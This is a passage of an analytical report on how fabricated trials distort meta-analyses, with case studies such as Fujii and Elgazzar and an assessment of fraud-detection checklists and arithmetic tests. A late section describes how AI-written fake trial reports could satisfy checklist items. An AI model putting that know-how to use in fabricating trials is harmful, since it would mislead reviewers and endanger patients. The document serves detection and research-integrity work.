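Pooling a false trial will barely change some reviews but will alter the conclusions of others. The effect depends mainly on the trial's weight in the meta-analysis and how far its invented result lies from the genuine ones.

### How a meta-analysis weights its trials

Many trials report a risk ratio, such as the share of treated patients who died divided by the share of control patients who died. A ratio below 1 favours the treatment. Meta-analysts pool the logarithms of these ratios, so that no effect is 0 and a halved risk is −0.693. Each trial also has a standard error (SE), which measures how far chance alone could have moved its result. Inverse-variance weighting gives precise trials more influence:

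weight = 1 / SE²

pooled log risk ratio = sum of (weight × log risk ratio) / sum of weights

The standard error of the pooled result is 1 / √(sum of weights), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side.

The standard error depends on how many patients and events a trial reports, which a fabricator can choose freely. A trial that reports 56 deaths among 400 treated patients and 112 among 400 controls has a standard error of about 0.15. *A meta-analysis of prevention of postoperative nausea and vomiting* (Carlisle, 2012) points out that a trial's weight reflects its sample size and event rate, not the integrity of its data.

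Meta-analysts choose between two ways of pooling. Fixed-effect pooling assumes that every trial estimates the same true effect, so the results differ only by chance. Random-effects pooling assumes that the true effect itself varies, for example because the trials enrolled different patients or used different doses. It estimates the variance of the true effects, called τ² (tau squared), from how much the trials disagree beyond chance, and adds it to each trial's own variance:

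weight = 1 / (SE² + τ²)

Adding the same amount to every trial's variance makes the weights more equal, so small trials gain influence and the pooled result's confidence interval widens. Reviewers also report I², the percentage of the variation between trials that chance doesn't explain.

### One fake among honest trials

Suppose five honest trials of a useless drug each find exactly no effect, with a standard error of 0.20, so each has a weight of 1/0.04 = 25. A sixth, fake trial reports a halved risk with a standard error of 0.15, so its weight is 1/0.0225 = 44.4. The fake trial then has 26% of the total weight of 169.4.

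The fixed-effect log risk ratio is 0.26 × −0.693 = −0.18, or a risk ratio of 0.83 with an interval of 0.72 to 0.97. The reviewers would report that a useless drug cuts the risk by a statistically significant 17%.

Random-effects pooling starts from Cochran's Q, a standard measure of how much the trials disagree, which is 15.7 here, compared with about 5 expected from chance alone. From the excess, the widely used DerSimonian–Laird formula gives a between-trial variance (τ²) of 0.077. Each honest trial now has a weight of 8.5 and the fake has a weight of 10, so the fake's share falls to 19%. The pooled risk ratio is 0.88, with an interval of 0.67 to 1.15. The result is no longer significant, mainly because the interval is wider, but the estimate is still wrong by 12%.

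With twenty honest trials instead of five, the fake trial has 8% of the weight, and the fixed-effect result is 0.95 (0.87 to 1.03). Random-effects pooling gives the same result, because the 21 trials' results vary no more than chance would predict, so τ² is zero. In this example, the false benefit loses significance under fixed-effect pooling once there are nine honest trials.

More fakes with the same invented result quickly undo the protection from random effects:

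| Trials pooled | Fixed-effect risk ratio | Random-effects risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20 honest, 1 fake | 0.95 (0.87–1.03) | 0.95 (0.87–1.03) |
| 5 honest, 1 fake | 0.83 (0.72–0.97) | 0.88 (0.67–1.15) |
| 5 honest, 2 fakes | 0.75 (0.66–0.86) | 0.81 (0.61–1.06) |
| 5 honest, 3 fakes | 0.70 (0.62–0.79) | 0.76 (0.58–0.98) |

Results from honest trials scatter around the truth, so the result of an actual meta-analysis could be above or below these figures. One fake trial in six is still realistic, since it matches the typical affected meta-analysis in the study by Xu and colleagues.

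For fixed-effect pooling, a simple rule gives the size of the error:

shift in the pooled log risk ratio = false trials' share of the weight × (their log risk ratio − the honest log risk ratio)

The rule makes it possible to compare four well-documented cases, even though they involve different drugs and different kinds of misconduct.

### Fujii's trials of drugs against nausea

The Japanese anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii and his co-authors published at least 168 randomised trials. Many tested drugs against nausea and vomiting after surgery, especially granisetron. In his 2012 article, Carlisle pooled Fujii's trials with those by other authors, then separated the two groups.

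Fujii's group published 28 of the 44 trials that compared granisetron with a control treatment for preventing nausea. With all 44 trials, the risk ratio was 0.49 (0.42 to 0.58). Without Fujii's trials it was 0.64 (0.54 to 0.77), and Fujii's trials alone gave 0.40 (0.32 to 0.49). Granisetron therefore works, but it prevents about a third of cases of nausea rather than the half suggested by the full set of trials.

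Random-effects pooling can reduce the influence of one large fake trial but increase that of many small ones, as it did with Fujii's. His trials were mostly small and reported few events. Judging by the patient counts that Carlisle lists, they would hold about 11% of the weight in a fixed-effect analysis but around 40% in a random-effects one. Removing them would raise the fixed-effect risk ratio from about 0.66 to 0.71, a much smaller change than the random-effects one from 0.49 to 0.64.

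In the study by Xu and colleagues, the droperidol comparison lost 16 of its 19 trials to retraction, and Fujii almost certainly wrote those 16. The comparison comes from the 2006 Cochrane review *Drugs for preventing postoperative nausea and vomiting*, by Carlisle and a co-author. With all 19 trials, patients on droperidol were more likely to feel nauseous than patients on granisetron (risk ratio 1.36, 1.05 to 1.77). With only the three unretracted trials, the ratio was 0.94 (0.67 to 1.33), which is no clear difference. Xu and colleagues don't name the retracted trials' authors in their summary of the example, but Carlisle counted exactly 16 trials by Fujii on this comparison and outcome in a 2012 article. Carlisle also counted four trials by other researchers, one more than the three in the review, but the fourth could easily have appeared after the review's search ended in 2004.

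Nearly all of that review's evidence on the choice between these two drugs came from one group, even though the review included 737 studies.

In Fujii's trials, granisetron also worked better in combination with another anti-nausea drug, while other authors' trials showed no such synergy for any drug. Fujii's trials also gave the false impression that patients who felt sick after granisetron rarely needed further treatment. Carlisle found that about one in five needed it in Fujii's trials, compared with one in two in everybody else's.

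The errors probably cost money too. In 2009 a dose of granisetron cost £11.46 in Britain, compared with £0.56 for metoclopramide, an older drug. Carlisle argued that doctors had wrongly dismissed cheap drugs as ineffective. *Systemic metoclopramide to prevent postoperative nausea and vomiting*, a meta-analysis of 30 trials that left out Fujii's work, found that metoclopramide cut the odds of sickness in the first 24 hours by 42%. Granisetron still worked better than metoclopramide in trials by other authors, so using the older drug would have saved money but left some patients worse off.

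Peter Kranke and two co-authors gave the first public warning in 2000, in a letter that called Fujii's data "incredibly nice" and pointed out that the numbers of patients with headaches were suspiciously similar across his trials. The next year they calculated how much granisetron's effect depended on his trials. Journals took no effective action until 2012, when Carlisle published a statistical analysis of the 168 trials, and 23 editors-in-chief asked Fujii's employers to establish whether the data were authentic. By then, 18 years had passed since the earliest of the pooled trials.

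### Boldt's trials of hydroxyethyl starch

Hydroxyethyl starch is a fluid that doctors infuse to restore a patient's blood volume. The German anaesthetist Joachim Boldt published many studies that supported its use. *Association of hydroxyethyl starch administration with mortality and acute kidney injury* (Zarychanski, Abou-Setta and colleagues, 2013) compared the starch with other fluids in critically ill patients. Its mortality analysis covered 10,880 patients, including 590 from seven of Boldt's trials.

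The pooled risk ratio for death with hydroxyethyl starch was 1.07 (1.00 to 1.14) when Boldt's trials were included and 1.09 (1.02 to 1.17) without them. Boldt's seven trials alone gave 0.91 (0.74 to 1.12), according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Fluid replacement with hydroxyethyl starch increases risk of mortality*.

This tiny shift, from an estimated 12 excess deaths per 1,000 patients to 15, made the result statistically significant. A reader who looked at the estimate rather than its significance would have been worried about starch either way. With Boldt's trials excluded, Zarychanski and colleagues also found that starch raised the risk of kidney failure by 27% and the use of treatments such as dialysis by 32%. They concluded that doctors should not use it for this purpose.

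Boldt's trials had only 5% of the patients but about 10% of the weight, calculated from the published intervals. Weight depends more on the number of deaths than of patients, so a small trial in very sick people can have more weight than its size suggests.

The case began when readers noticed that the measurements in a paper Boldt published in *Anesthesia and Analgesia* in 2009 varied too little, and the journal retracted it. An investigation then found that he had failed to get ethics approval and had fabricated data, according to Medical Xpress' *Intravenous fluid used for critically ill patients linked with adverse outcomes* (2013). Boldt was an author of seven of the studies in an earlier meta-analysis, *Renal outcomes and mortality following hydroxyethyl starch resuscitation of critically ill patients*, so editors attached a warning advising readers to interpret it "with extreme caution"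 until a new analysis appeared.

Zarychanski and colleagues removed seven trials by Boldt that no journal had retracted. MDedge's *Hydroxyethyl starch riskier acute fluid resuscitation* explains that he had published them before 1999, the cut-off date for the investigation. A search of a retraction database would therefore not have flagged them. Nobody has shown that they were false, and the case for excluding them rests on Boldt's later conduct. The scandal came more than ten years after their publication.

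### Poldermans's trials of beta-blockers

Beta-blockers slow the heart, so giving them before surgery might protect patients from heart attacks. The Dutch researcher Don Poldermans tested this idea in a series of trials called DECREASE. He stopped the first trial early, reporting a large survival benefit, and published it in 1999.

*Quantity Over Quality* describes how quickly American health bodies acted on it. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality listed the treatment as a clear opportunity to improve safety, the National Quality Forum included it among 30 recommended safe practices, and other organisations made it a measure of the quality of care.

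In nine trials by other researchers, 162 of 5,264 patients who started beta-blockers before surgery died, compared with 129 of 5,265 on placebo. The pooled risk ratio was 1.27 (1.01 to 1.60), or about six extra deaths per 1,000 patients. The two DECREASE trials that reported deaths gave a risk ratio of 0.42 (0.15 to 1.23). Fixed-effect pooling of the two results gives 1.21 (0.96 to 1.51), so the increase in deaths is no longer statistically significant once DECREASE is included.

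DECREASE had only about 5% of the weight in that calculation, but it had so much influence because its result was extreme and the evidence of harm was only just statistically significant. With DECREASE in the pool, European guideline writers concluded that beta-blockers had a neutral effect on deaths. This let them focus on the reduction in non-fatal heart attacks, which the other trials had also found.

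A second reanalysis, *Perioperative beta blockade in noncardiac surgery* (2014), found a similar contrast for deaths from heart and vascular disease. The risk ratio was 0.17 (0.05 to 0.64) in the DECREASE trials and 1.25 (0.92 to 1.71) in the others.

From 2011, an investigation at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam found missing and invented records in Poldermans's trials. In one trial, the investigators could not find a case record form for any of the 101 patients. In another, the researchers had invented the committee that supposedly judged the outcomes. In a third, the raw data were fictitious.

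The inquiry went back only ten years, so nobody examined the 1999 trial, and there is no proof that it was false. Boldt's early trials went unexamined for the same reason. The misconduct came to light 12 years after the 1999 trial, and two years later the European and American guidelines still recommended the treatment.

Without the DECREASE trials, one very large trial, POISE, dominates the remaining evidence. It enrolled more than 8,000 patients and started the drug a few hours before surgery, at a dose that some doctors considered too high. Some cardiologists thought that starting earlier and raising the dose gradually would be safer, but their main evidence was DECREASE. The 2014 reanalysis found that the difference between DECREASE and the other trials remained when POISE was excluded. But it concluded that, without DECREASE, there was too little evidence about starting the drug two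 or more days before surgery.

### Elgazzar's trial of ivermectin

In November 2020 Ahmed Elgazzar of Benha University in Egypt and his co-authors posted a preprint reporting that ivermectin greatly reduced deaths from COVID-19. Reviewers pooled it within months. Andrew Hill, a pharmacologist at the University of Liverpool, presented an early meta-analysis with a risk ratio for death of 0.17 (0.08 to 0.35). *The Rise and Fall of Ivermectin* (2022), an NEJM blog post by Paul Sax, the editor who handled Hill's paper, reports that by the time the paper was published, additional trials had reduced the estimated survival benefit from 83% to 56%, which was still highly significant.

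The journal accepted the paper on 5 July 2021. About ten days later the preprint server withdrew Elgazzar's trial, in which the records of about 79 patients were nearly identical to those of other patients. Jack Lawrence, a medical student in London, was among the first to uncover the problems, according to CodeBlue's *Huge Study Claiming Ivermectin Effective Against Covid-19 Retracted Amid Fraud, Plagiarism Concerns* (2021). Grftr News' *Why Was a Major Study on Ivermectin for COVID-19 Just Retracted?* reports that the server acted soon after the site alerted it to the problems.

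Hill offered to retract the meta-analysis and redid it. The revised version, *Meta-analysis of Randomized Trials of Ivermectin to Treat SARS-CoV-2 Infection* (Hill, Garratt and colleagues, 2021), left out Elgazzar's trial and a Lebanese trial that also appeared to contain duplicated patients, as well as trials with a high risk of bias. The risk ratio for death was now 0.90 (0.57 to 1.42).

This before-and-after comparison exaggerates the effect of a single trial, because several others were removed at the same time. *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (2022), a further analysis by Hill's team, reports Elgazzar's trial separately from the trials with a low risk of bias. Elgazzar's trial had a risk ratio of 0.08 (0.02 to 0.35), while the low-risk trials had 0.96 (0.56 to 1.66). Pooling the two with a fixed-effect model gives about 0.70 (0.42 to 1.17). The fake trial could therefore create an apparent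 30% benefit on its own, but not a statistically significant one, and the published result also depended on the weaker trials.

*The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, a more recent meta-analysis of 40 trials, supports the corrected version. It found a risk ratio for death of 0.94 (0.74 to 1.20) among hospital patients and 0.88 (0.55 to 1.42) among outpatients.

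The preprint was withdrawn after eight months, which is very fast compared with the other cases. The drug had become a worldwide controversy, and outsiders were able to examine the dataset. Few false trials will attract as much attention. Hill had also tried the more usual check of contacting the researchers directly, and those behind the largest trial in his analysis repeatedly assured him that their data were sound.

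### When contamination matters most

The table compares the four cases. Its weights are estimates from the published intervals or patient counts, and the Elgazzar row includes only trials with a low risk of bias.

| Suspect trials | Share of the weight | Risk ratio in suspect trials | Risk ratio in other trials | Pooled risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujii, granisetron (random-effects) | About 40% | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
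| Fujii, granisetron (fixed-effect) | 11% | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Boldt, starch | 10% | 0.91 | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| Poldermans, beta-blockers | 5% | 0.42 | 1.27 | 1.21 |
| Elgazzar, ivermectin | 13% | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.70 |

A false trial distorts a pooled result most when few other trials contribute to it. Even a very large review may have only a few trials behind a particular result. *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19* (Hill, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2022) found only four trials to pool, including Elgazzar's.

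Removing retracted trials reversed the direction of the result in 11.6% of the analyses of harms that Xu and colleagues examined, compared with 8.0% of the analyses of benefits. They suggest that this is because harms are rarer and fewer trials report them. The typical analysis of harms had six trials and the typical analysis of benefits had seven, so rarity probably matters more. A false trial that reports no side effects can make a dangerous drug look safe, as Boldt's trials may have done.

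Very large invented effects move the estimate furthest, but they are also the easiest to notice. In the Liverpool School of Tropical Medicine's statement *Ivermectin treatment in humans for COVID-19*, Paul Garner, who coordinates Cochrane's infectious-disease group, said that some of the ivermectin effects were "frankly not credible" and had driven the conclusions of other reviews. A reviewer can easily exclude any trial whose effect is several times larger than the rest and rerun the analysis.

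An extreme result can also hide a real effect. Xu and colleagues give the example of a review of whether ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drugs, affect how far patients can walk. With four trials, two of them since retracted, the drugs appeared to increase walking distance by 126 units, but the interval ran from −95 to 346. Without the retracted trials, the pooled result was a reduction of 47 units (24 to 71). The retracted trials disagreed so strongly with the others that they made the original interval too wide to show an effect in either direction. Two trials are too few to prove that the drugs do harm, but the original analysis showed no sign of it.

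Fakes that agree with each other are more dangerous than a single outlier, because reviewers generally treat agreement between trials as a reason for confidence. Fujii's 28 trials of granisetron against nausea had an I² of zero, compared with 66% for other authors' trials, so their results were closer together than those of genuine trials usually are. A reviewer who looked only at I² would have found Fujii's trials more reassuring than the others. In Fujii's trials, the two arms of a trial had exactly the same reported rate of a side effect in 128 of 159 comparisons, against 12 of 102 for other authors.

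A fake trial is hardest to notice when it agrees with the honest trials. Suppose five honest trials, each with a standard error of 0.20, all find a risk ratio of 0.85. Together they give 0.85 (95% CI 0.71 to 1.01), which is not quite significant. Adding a fake trial that copies their result, with a standard error of 0.15, leaves the estimate at 0.85 and I² at zero but narrows the interval to 0.73 to 0.99. The treatment now appears to have a proven benefit.

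AI-fabricated trials may be more likely to agree with the existing evidence than to contradict it, because someone who asks a model for plausible results will probably get an effect close to those already published, and an extreme result would attract attention. If so, they would reverse fewer conclusions than Fujii's or Elgazzar's trials did, but they could still make uncertain results look firm. The past cases also overstate the typical shift because a false trial that changes nothing gives people little reason to investigate it. Xu and colleagues' figure of 16% for changes in significance is therefore a better starting point for a forecast than any of the four cases.

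## Checking trial reports with trustworthiness checklists

Removing a false trial before pooling keeps it from shifting a review's result. Risk-of-bias tools don't identify these trials, so researchers have written separate checklists of warning signs, such as more patients than the hospital could have treated in the study period. To use them, reviewers need only the published report, the registry entry and some time to search online. Reviewers who use the checklists probably catch only a minority of false trials, and they also end up doubting many genuine ones.

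### Cochrane's policy

Cochrane announced a policy on problematic studies in a 2021 editorial, *When beauty is but skin deep*, partly because retractions come late. Under the policy, reviewers should leave potentially problematic trials out of a review, even if no journal has retracted them.

Cochrane acknowledged in its guidance that several methods of identifying such trials existed but didn't recommend one, so reviewers had to identify them without an agreed method. Alfirevic and Weeks (2024), in *Trustworthiness assessment of published clinical trials*, found 41 publications that proposed checks and condensed their 284 questions to 77.

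If a journal retracts a trial that is in a published Cochrane review, and the retraction meaningfully affects the review's conclusions, Cochrane decides whether to retract the review.

### How reviewers use INSPECT-SR

INSPECT-SR was written to fill that gap. The BMJ published it on 24 September 2026, and Cochrane has endorsed it for its own reviews, according to Cochrane's *New tool helps researchers spot problematic trials before they distort evidence*. Cochrane has added it to its teams' resources, but the announcement does not make it compulsory.

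The checklist has 21 questions in four domains, and a "yes" to any of them indicates a possible problem.

| Domain | Checks | What reviewers look for |
|---|---|---|
| Post-publication notices | 3 | A retraction, a published warning about the trial, or notices on the same team's other studies |
| Conduct, governance and transparency | 5 | Doubtful ethics approval, late or missing registration, mismatches with the registry entry, implausible recruitment, methods beyond the team's resources |
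| Text and figures | 2 | Copied text or tables, text that doesn't fit the study, manipulated or duplicated figures |
| Results | 11 | Implausible patients, outcomes or drop-out, numbers that don't add up, statistical errors, contradictions between tables, text and other papers on the trial |

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend the following procedure:

1. Two reviewers independently assess every eligible trial before anyone rates its risk of bias or extracts its data. At least one of them should know the medical field, but neither needs advanced statistics.
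2. Each reviewer answers the questions with "yes", "no", "unclear" or "not applicable". The search for retractions comes first because it is quick and often settles the matter.
3. After each domain, the reviewer chooses "no concerns", "some concerns" or "serious concerns". No fixed number of "yes" answers leads to a particular rating.
4. The overall rating is normally at least as severe as the worst domain rating, and "some concerns" in several domains can add up to "serious concerns". A reviewer who finds enough evidence for "serious concerns" can stop there.
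5. The two reviewers agree on a rating and write to the trial's authors about anything unclear.
6. The team excludes trials with serious concerns. It keeps trials with some concerns but compares the pooled result with and without them.

Cruz's mannitol trials would have been hard to judge with a checklist. When the Cochrane reviewers pooled the first two in 2003, journals had published no warnings about them, and few researchers registered their trials. The reports named no hospital, city or country, which should have raised doubts about whether the team could have run the trials as described and might have led to a rating of "some concerns". An analysis that left them out would then have had no trials, because they were the only two in the comparison. The evidence for "serious concerns" came later, from the letters to Cruz's co-authors.

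Wilkinson and colleagues give a more recent example, the Fetal Pillow, a device used in some caesarean births. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence reversed its recommendation on the device after a journal retracted a trial of it. The trial appears to contain statistical anomalies, some in the abstract, so a trustworthiness assessment might have kept it from informing the original recommendation.

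### Trying 72 checks on 95 trials

INSPECT-SR began as a much longer list of 72 candidate checks, which Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025) tried on 95 trials from 50 Cochrane reviews in *Assessing the feasibility and impact of clinical trial trustworthiness checks*. The assessors understood research methods but didn't need experience in investigating fraud, because the team wanted to know how ordinary reviewers would cope. The assessors had little or no familiarity with the topics of 23 of the 50 reviews.

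Assessors had some concerns about the authenticity of 24 trials (25%) and serious concerns about 6 (6%). Journals had attached a retraction or warning to only two of these 30 trials, so a search for notices would have missed the other 28.

The checks that trials failed most often were mainly about paperwork. In 81% of trials, the data were not public or it was doubtful whether they were. A statement of what each author did was missing or doubtful in 69%, advance registration in 56% and a funding source in 40%. Overall concern was more closely associated with several other checks, which covered implausible baseline or outcome data, contradictions between tables and text, and recruitment too fast for the time available or for how common the disease was.

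Some of the statistical checks probably raised false alarms. A test comparing how much patients' measurements varied within each group flagged 28% of trials, but it often gives false alarms when measurements are skewed, as many medical measurements are. Assessors also questioned the reported statistical test results in about a fifth of trials, but recalculating from rounded averages can produce small differences even in an honest paper.

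Risk-of-bias ratings were associated with assessors' concerns only for allocation concealment, the safeguard missing from the mannitol reports. Assessors doubted trials that reviewers had rated as low or unclear risk on this item more often than those rated as high risk. Several types of bias were tested, so this could be chance, but it is what one would expect if fabricators describe perfect methods.

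Removing all 30 doubted trials left 11 of the 50 meta-analyses (22%) with no trials. That figure exaggerates the usual effect, because the team chose only meta-analyses with five or fewer trials, and more than half had just one. In the meta-analyses that still had trials, no result gained or lost statistical significance. The standard error rose by an average of 19% for yes-or-no outcomes, such as death, and 5% for measurements, such as blood pressure.

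The team then asked a wider group of experts and likely users to score the checks for usefulness from 1 to 9. To pass, a check needed a score of at least 7 from 80% of the 134 people who completed the final round. Twenty-nine checks passed, and these were cut to 21 in a series of meetings. The final list has no questions about public data, authors' contributions or funding.

### TRACT and its missing pass mark

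The main alternative comes from a group led by Ben Mol, the obstetrician who has alleged problems in hundreds of trials. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* (Mol, Lai and colleagues, 2023) draws on the group's assessments of more than 300 trials in women's health. The checklist has 19 items in seven domains: governance, authors, plausibility of the treatment methods, timeframe, drop-out, baseline characteristics and outcomes. Reviewers rate each item as no concern, some concern or major concern.

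Many of its items are more specific than those in INSPECT-SR. Major concerns include a final sample size that differs from the registered plan by more than 15%, and a trial that began after 2010 without being registered in advance. Reviewers also look for teams of three or fewer authors, researchers who lead more than about three trials a year, and drop-outs that leave exactly 50 or 100 patients in each group.

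Mol and colleagues intended TRACT as a first filter. If most items are major concerns, they recommend a fuller investigation that includes the original patient data. They haven't set a cut-off for smaller numbers of concerns, so review teams have made up their own:

- In *Oral misoprostol (PGE1) vs vaginal dinoprostone (PGE2) for labor induction*, the reviewers applied TRACT only to trials whose authors had not shared patient data. They accepted scores of 8 or less, a limit they called arbitrary.
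- In *Oocyte maturation triggering in high responders in IVF treatment*, they included only trials that met "high integrity standards", and a lack of advance registration was one of the reasons for exclusion.
- In *Preconception lifestyle interventions for women*, they emailed the authors of doubtful trials and set a trial aside as "awaiting classification" if they got no adequate answer.

The same unregistered trial, whose author doesn't answer email, could therefore be included, excluded or left undecided, depending on who reviewed it.

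### Whether two reviewers would agree

In TRACT's pilot, users who assessed the same articles agreed on 65% of their yes-or-no answers, not much better than the 50% expected from coin tosses. They disagreed most about whether a trial's effect was much larger than in other trials on the topic, partly because some of them didn't know the field.

Weibel and colleagues had two people rate each of their 206 COVID-19 trials with a similar tool. The overall ratings matched for 143 trials (69%). The pairs disagreed on only 5% of trials when checking for retractions, but on 49% when judging whether the results were plausible. They also disagreed on 37% when checking registration, which is surprising because registrations are dated. The experts rated registration as no concern more often than the beginners did.

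No comparable test of the finished INSPECT-SR seems to exist. In user testing, 37 of 40 people thought their own judgements were reasonable, but a second person might have judged differently. Having two reviewers confer should reduce differences within a team, though not between teams.

Wilkinson and colleagues also warn against measuring the tool's accuracy by comparing its ratings with retractions, because the decision to retract is partly arbitrary. They are right, since a checklist that found only retracted trials would be useless. But this leaves forecasters without a measured detection rate.

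### The hours for a 30-trial review

User testers took a median of 45 minutes to assess a trial with INSPECT-SR, and the middle half of assessments took between 27 and 74 minutes. If two reviewers each assess all 30 trials in a review, they make 60 assessments, so each extra minute per assessment adds an hour to the total.

| Task | Person-hours |
|---|---|
| 60 assessments at 45 minutes each | 45 |
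| Two reviewers discussing each trial for 10 minutes | 10 |
| Writing to the authors of 10 doubtful trials, an hour each | 10 |
| Total | 65 |

The times for discussion and letters are assumptions, and the figure of ten doubtful trials is based on the 95-trial study, in which assessors doubted one trial in three. The total ranges from 47 to 94 hours, depending on whether the quicker or slower assessment time is used. The average assessment time may be higher than the median because a few trials take very long, but the testers were using the tool for the first time with only brief guidance, so experienced assessors may be faster.

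The 72-check list would have taken far longer. Assessors needed more than three hours for 40 of the 95 trials (42%) and between 90 minutes and three hours for another 29. Even if every trial had taken the shortest time in its band, two reviewers would together have spent over 100 hours checking 30 trials.

Sixty-five hours is less than two working weeks for one person. That adds little to a Cochrane review that takes two years, but it is a much bigger burden for a rapid review. Waiting for authors to reply also takes weeks, however quickly the letters are written. Wilkinson and colleagues ask funders to allow for the extra money and time.

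### Objections and replies

The most serious practical objection to checklists is that they exclude honest trials with poor reports. The 95-trial study gives this objection some support, since more than half of the trials failed or possibly failed the check for advance registration, and few people would believe that half of all trials are false. Old trials are at a particular disadvantage because they may fail even if they followed every rule of their time.

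Wilkinson and colleagues reply that a "yes" should not automatically lead to "serious concerns", and that reviewers should contact authors before they decide. They also advise against some checks from other tools, such as penalising a trial for recruiting fewer patients than planned. Their approach is a good answer to the danger of mechanical exclusion, but it relies on replies from authors and on the judgement of individual reviewers, who often disagree. Weeks's team never received a reply from authors for about two-thirds of the doubtful pregnancy trials.

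Checklists may also be unfair to researchers in poorer countries. A small team without a statistician or a trials unit will have fewer authors, which counts against it in TRACT. A crowded public hospital may recruit patients faster than a reviewer in a rich country thinks possible. Mol and colleagues tell users to look up how common the disease is and how many patients the hospital treats before judging recruitment, but a hurried reviewer may not.

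Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the earlier lack of standards was potentially inequitable, since reviewers could doubt whomever they liked without explaining why. Reviewers using INSPECT-SR ask the same questions of every trial and publish their reasons. The final list also left out a question about whether generic language in the statistics section suggested a lack of expert help. That question would have penalised teams that couldn't afford a statistician.

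Reviewers must still judge whether a team had the resources for its methods, though the current *INSPECT-SR Guidance* has reworded the question to ask whether the study could plausibly have been conducted as reported. A prejudiced reviewer could answer it wrongly. Nobody seems to have compared how often reviewers doubt genuine trials from rich and poor countries, so the size of the problem is unclear.

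A checklist can't prove fraud, and publishing a decision to exclude a trial may harm an innocent researcher. Wilkinson and colleagues describe INSPECT-SR as a test of trustworthiness that can't distinguish fraud from honest errors serious enough to invalidate a study, and they insist that a concern is not an accusation. Mol and colleagues are stricter and argue that authors should have to prove that their papers are sound.

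The damage to reputations is harder to dismiss, because readers may take "serious concerns" as a euphemism for fraud. Publishing the specific reasons for the concerns helps, because researchers can then respond to them.

### What an AI-written report would pass

The checks that honest trials failed most often are also the easiest for AI to satisfy. A language model will add a funding source, a statement of each author's contribution and a specific description of the statistics to any report. It can also invent a spreadsheet for the authors to share, so the fake would do better on data availability than most of the 95 trials. The longest list would therefore flag many honest old trials but do little to catch new fakes.

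The final INSPECT-SR avoids those checks, but a careful fabricator could still satisfy most of its 21 checks by writing well. A model can produce new text and figures, so the search for copied material would find nothing. If it calculates every table from a single invented dataset, the totals, percentages and statistical results will agree with one another, whereas earlier fabricators who typed in numbers by hand often got these wrong. A new fake also has no retraction or warning until somebody complains. Some specialist tests examine the reported numbers and patient data more closely than a checklist can.

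Four of the 21 checks depend mainly on facts outside the report: the authors' other papers, the registration date, recruitment, and the team's resources. Ethics approval is a fifth if reviewers contact the ethics committee. Registration is the easiest of these to satisfy, because a fabricator only has to register early and wait.

Recruitment is harder to fake on a large scale. Suppose that a hospital sees 200 patients a year with the condition, that half meet the entry criteria, and that half of those agree to take part. It can then recruit 50 patients a year, or 75 in an 18-month trial. A reviewer who knows this will doubt a report that it recruited 400. A fabricator could ask a model for a believable number, but a fake trial of 75 patients would have only about a fifth of the weight of one with 400 in a fixed-effect meta-analysis. The check therefore limits how far a single fake can move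 a result, even when it doesn't detect the fake. Several small fakes could together have the same weight as a large one, though a researcher who publishes many trials a year will fail one of TRACT's items.

Mol and colleagues admit that fabricators could use their checklist as instructions. Wilkinson and colleagues expect INSPECT-SR to detect and deter many more fakes than it helps to create, because many fabricators have so far assumed that nobody would look. That seems right for the existing literature, which nobody can rewrite to pass the checks, but less convincing for future trials. Wilkinson and colleagues say it is unclear whether people will manage to get round the tool with language models.

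We can only roughly estimate what share of false trials the checklists catch, using indirect evidence. Assessors had serious concerns about 6 of the 95 trials. If 10% of trials are false, about 9 or 10 of the 95 would be false, so excluding the six would have caught at most about 60% of the false trials, and fewer if some of the six were genuine.

At the other extreme, Carlisle identified 3 zombies among 373 manuscripts without spreadsheets. If 10% of those manuscripts were false, he caught about 8% of the false ones. A checklist would probably catch more, because he had no set list of questions and had requested spreadsheets for many of the trials that looked suspicious. A defensible range for the share of false trials a checklist would catch is 10% to 60%, with 30% as a working figure. For trials faked with current AI tools, 15% seems more realistic, but it is little more than a guess.

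If reviewers catch 30% of false trials, 65 hours of work on a review of 30 trials, three of them false, would remove about one of the three. The effect on all reviews depends on how many teams do this checking. The 9,323 Cochrane reviews that researchers searched for authors with many retractions are about 4% of the 240,170 reviews in Tang and Cai's search, though the two counts may cover different years. If only Cochrane's reviewers adopted INSPECT-SR and they caught 30% of false trials, they would prevent about 1% of all uses of false trials in reviews. The benefit to patients could be larger, because guideline committees rely heavily on Cochrane.

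## Testing the reported numbers and the patient data

Reviewers who use a checklist to judge whether a trial is believable often disagree, and arithmetic checks leave less room for opinion. Data from real patients follow certain rules, which people who invent numbers tend to break if they don't know them. Some tests of these rules need only the published tables, while others need the individual participant data. Both kinds work best on fakes that people made by hand.

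### Averages that cannot exist

Suppose 25 patients each rate their pain as a whole number from 0 to 10, and the paper reports an average of 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 86 gives an average of 3.44, and a total of 87 gives 3.48. No set of ratings can average 3.47, so the reported average is wrong.

*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) introduced the GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means) check. A reviewer multiplies the reported average by the number of patients, rounds the product to a whole number, divides that by the number of patients and checks whether the answer matches the reported average.

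The test works best in small groups. With 25 patients, an average can have only 25 of the 100 possible two-digit decimal endings, so a made-up average would fail three times out of four. With 75 patients it would fail one time in four, though there is only an 18% chance that six made-up averages would all pass. From 100 patients upwards, the test stops working because practically every average with two decimal places is possible.

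Medical papers often report averages to one decimal place, which lowers the test's limit to ten patients. Percentages are more useful because a percentage with one decimal place is a fraction with three, so the test works up to 1,000 patients. Brown and Heathers give the example of 29.1% of 847 people, which is impossible because 246 people make 29.0% and 247 make 29.2%.

A related test, GRIMMER, checks the standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around the average. According to *GRIMMER basics*, a guide to software for the test, the reported figure must be one that a set of whole numbers with a permitted total could produce. For example, if five patients have whole-number scores that average exactly 3, the smallest possible standard deviations are 0, 0.71, 1.00, 1.22 and 1.41, so a reported value of 1.10 cannot be right.

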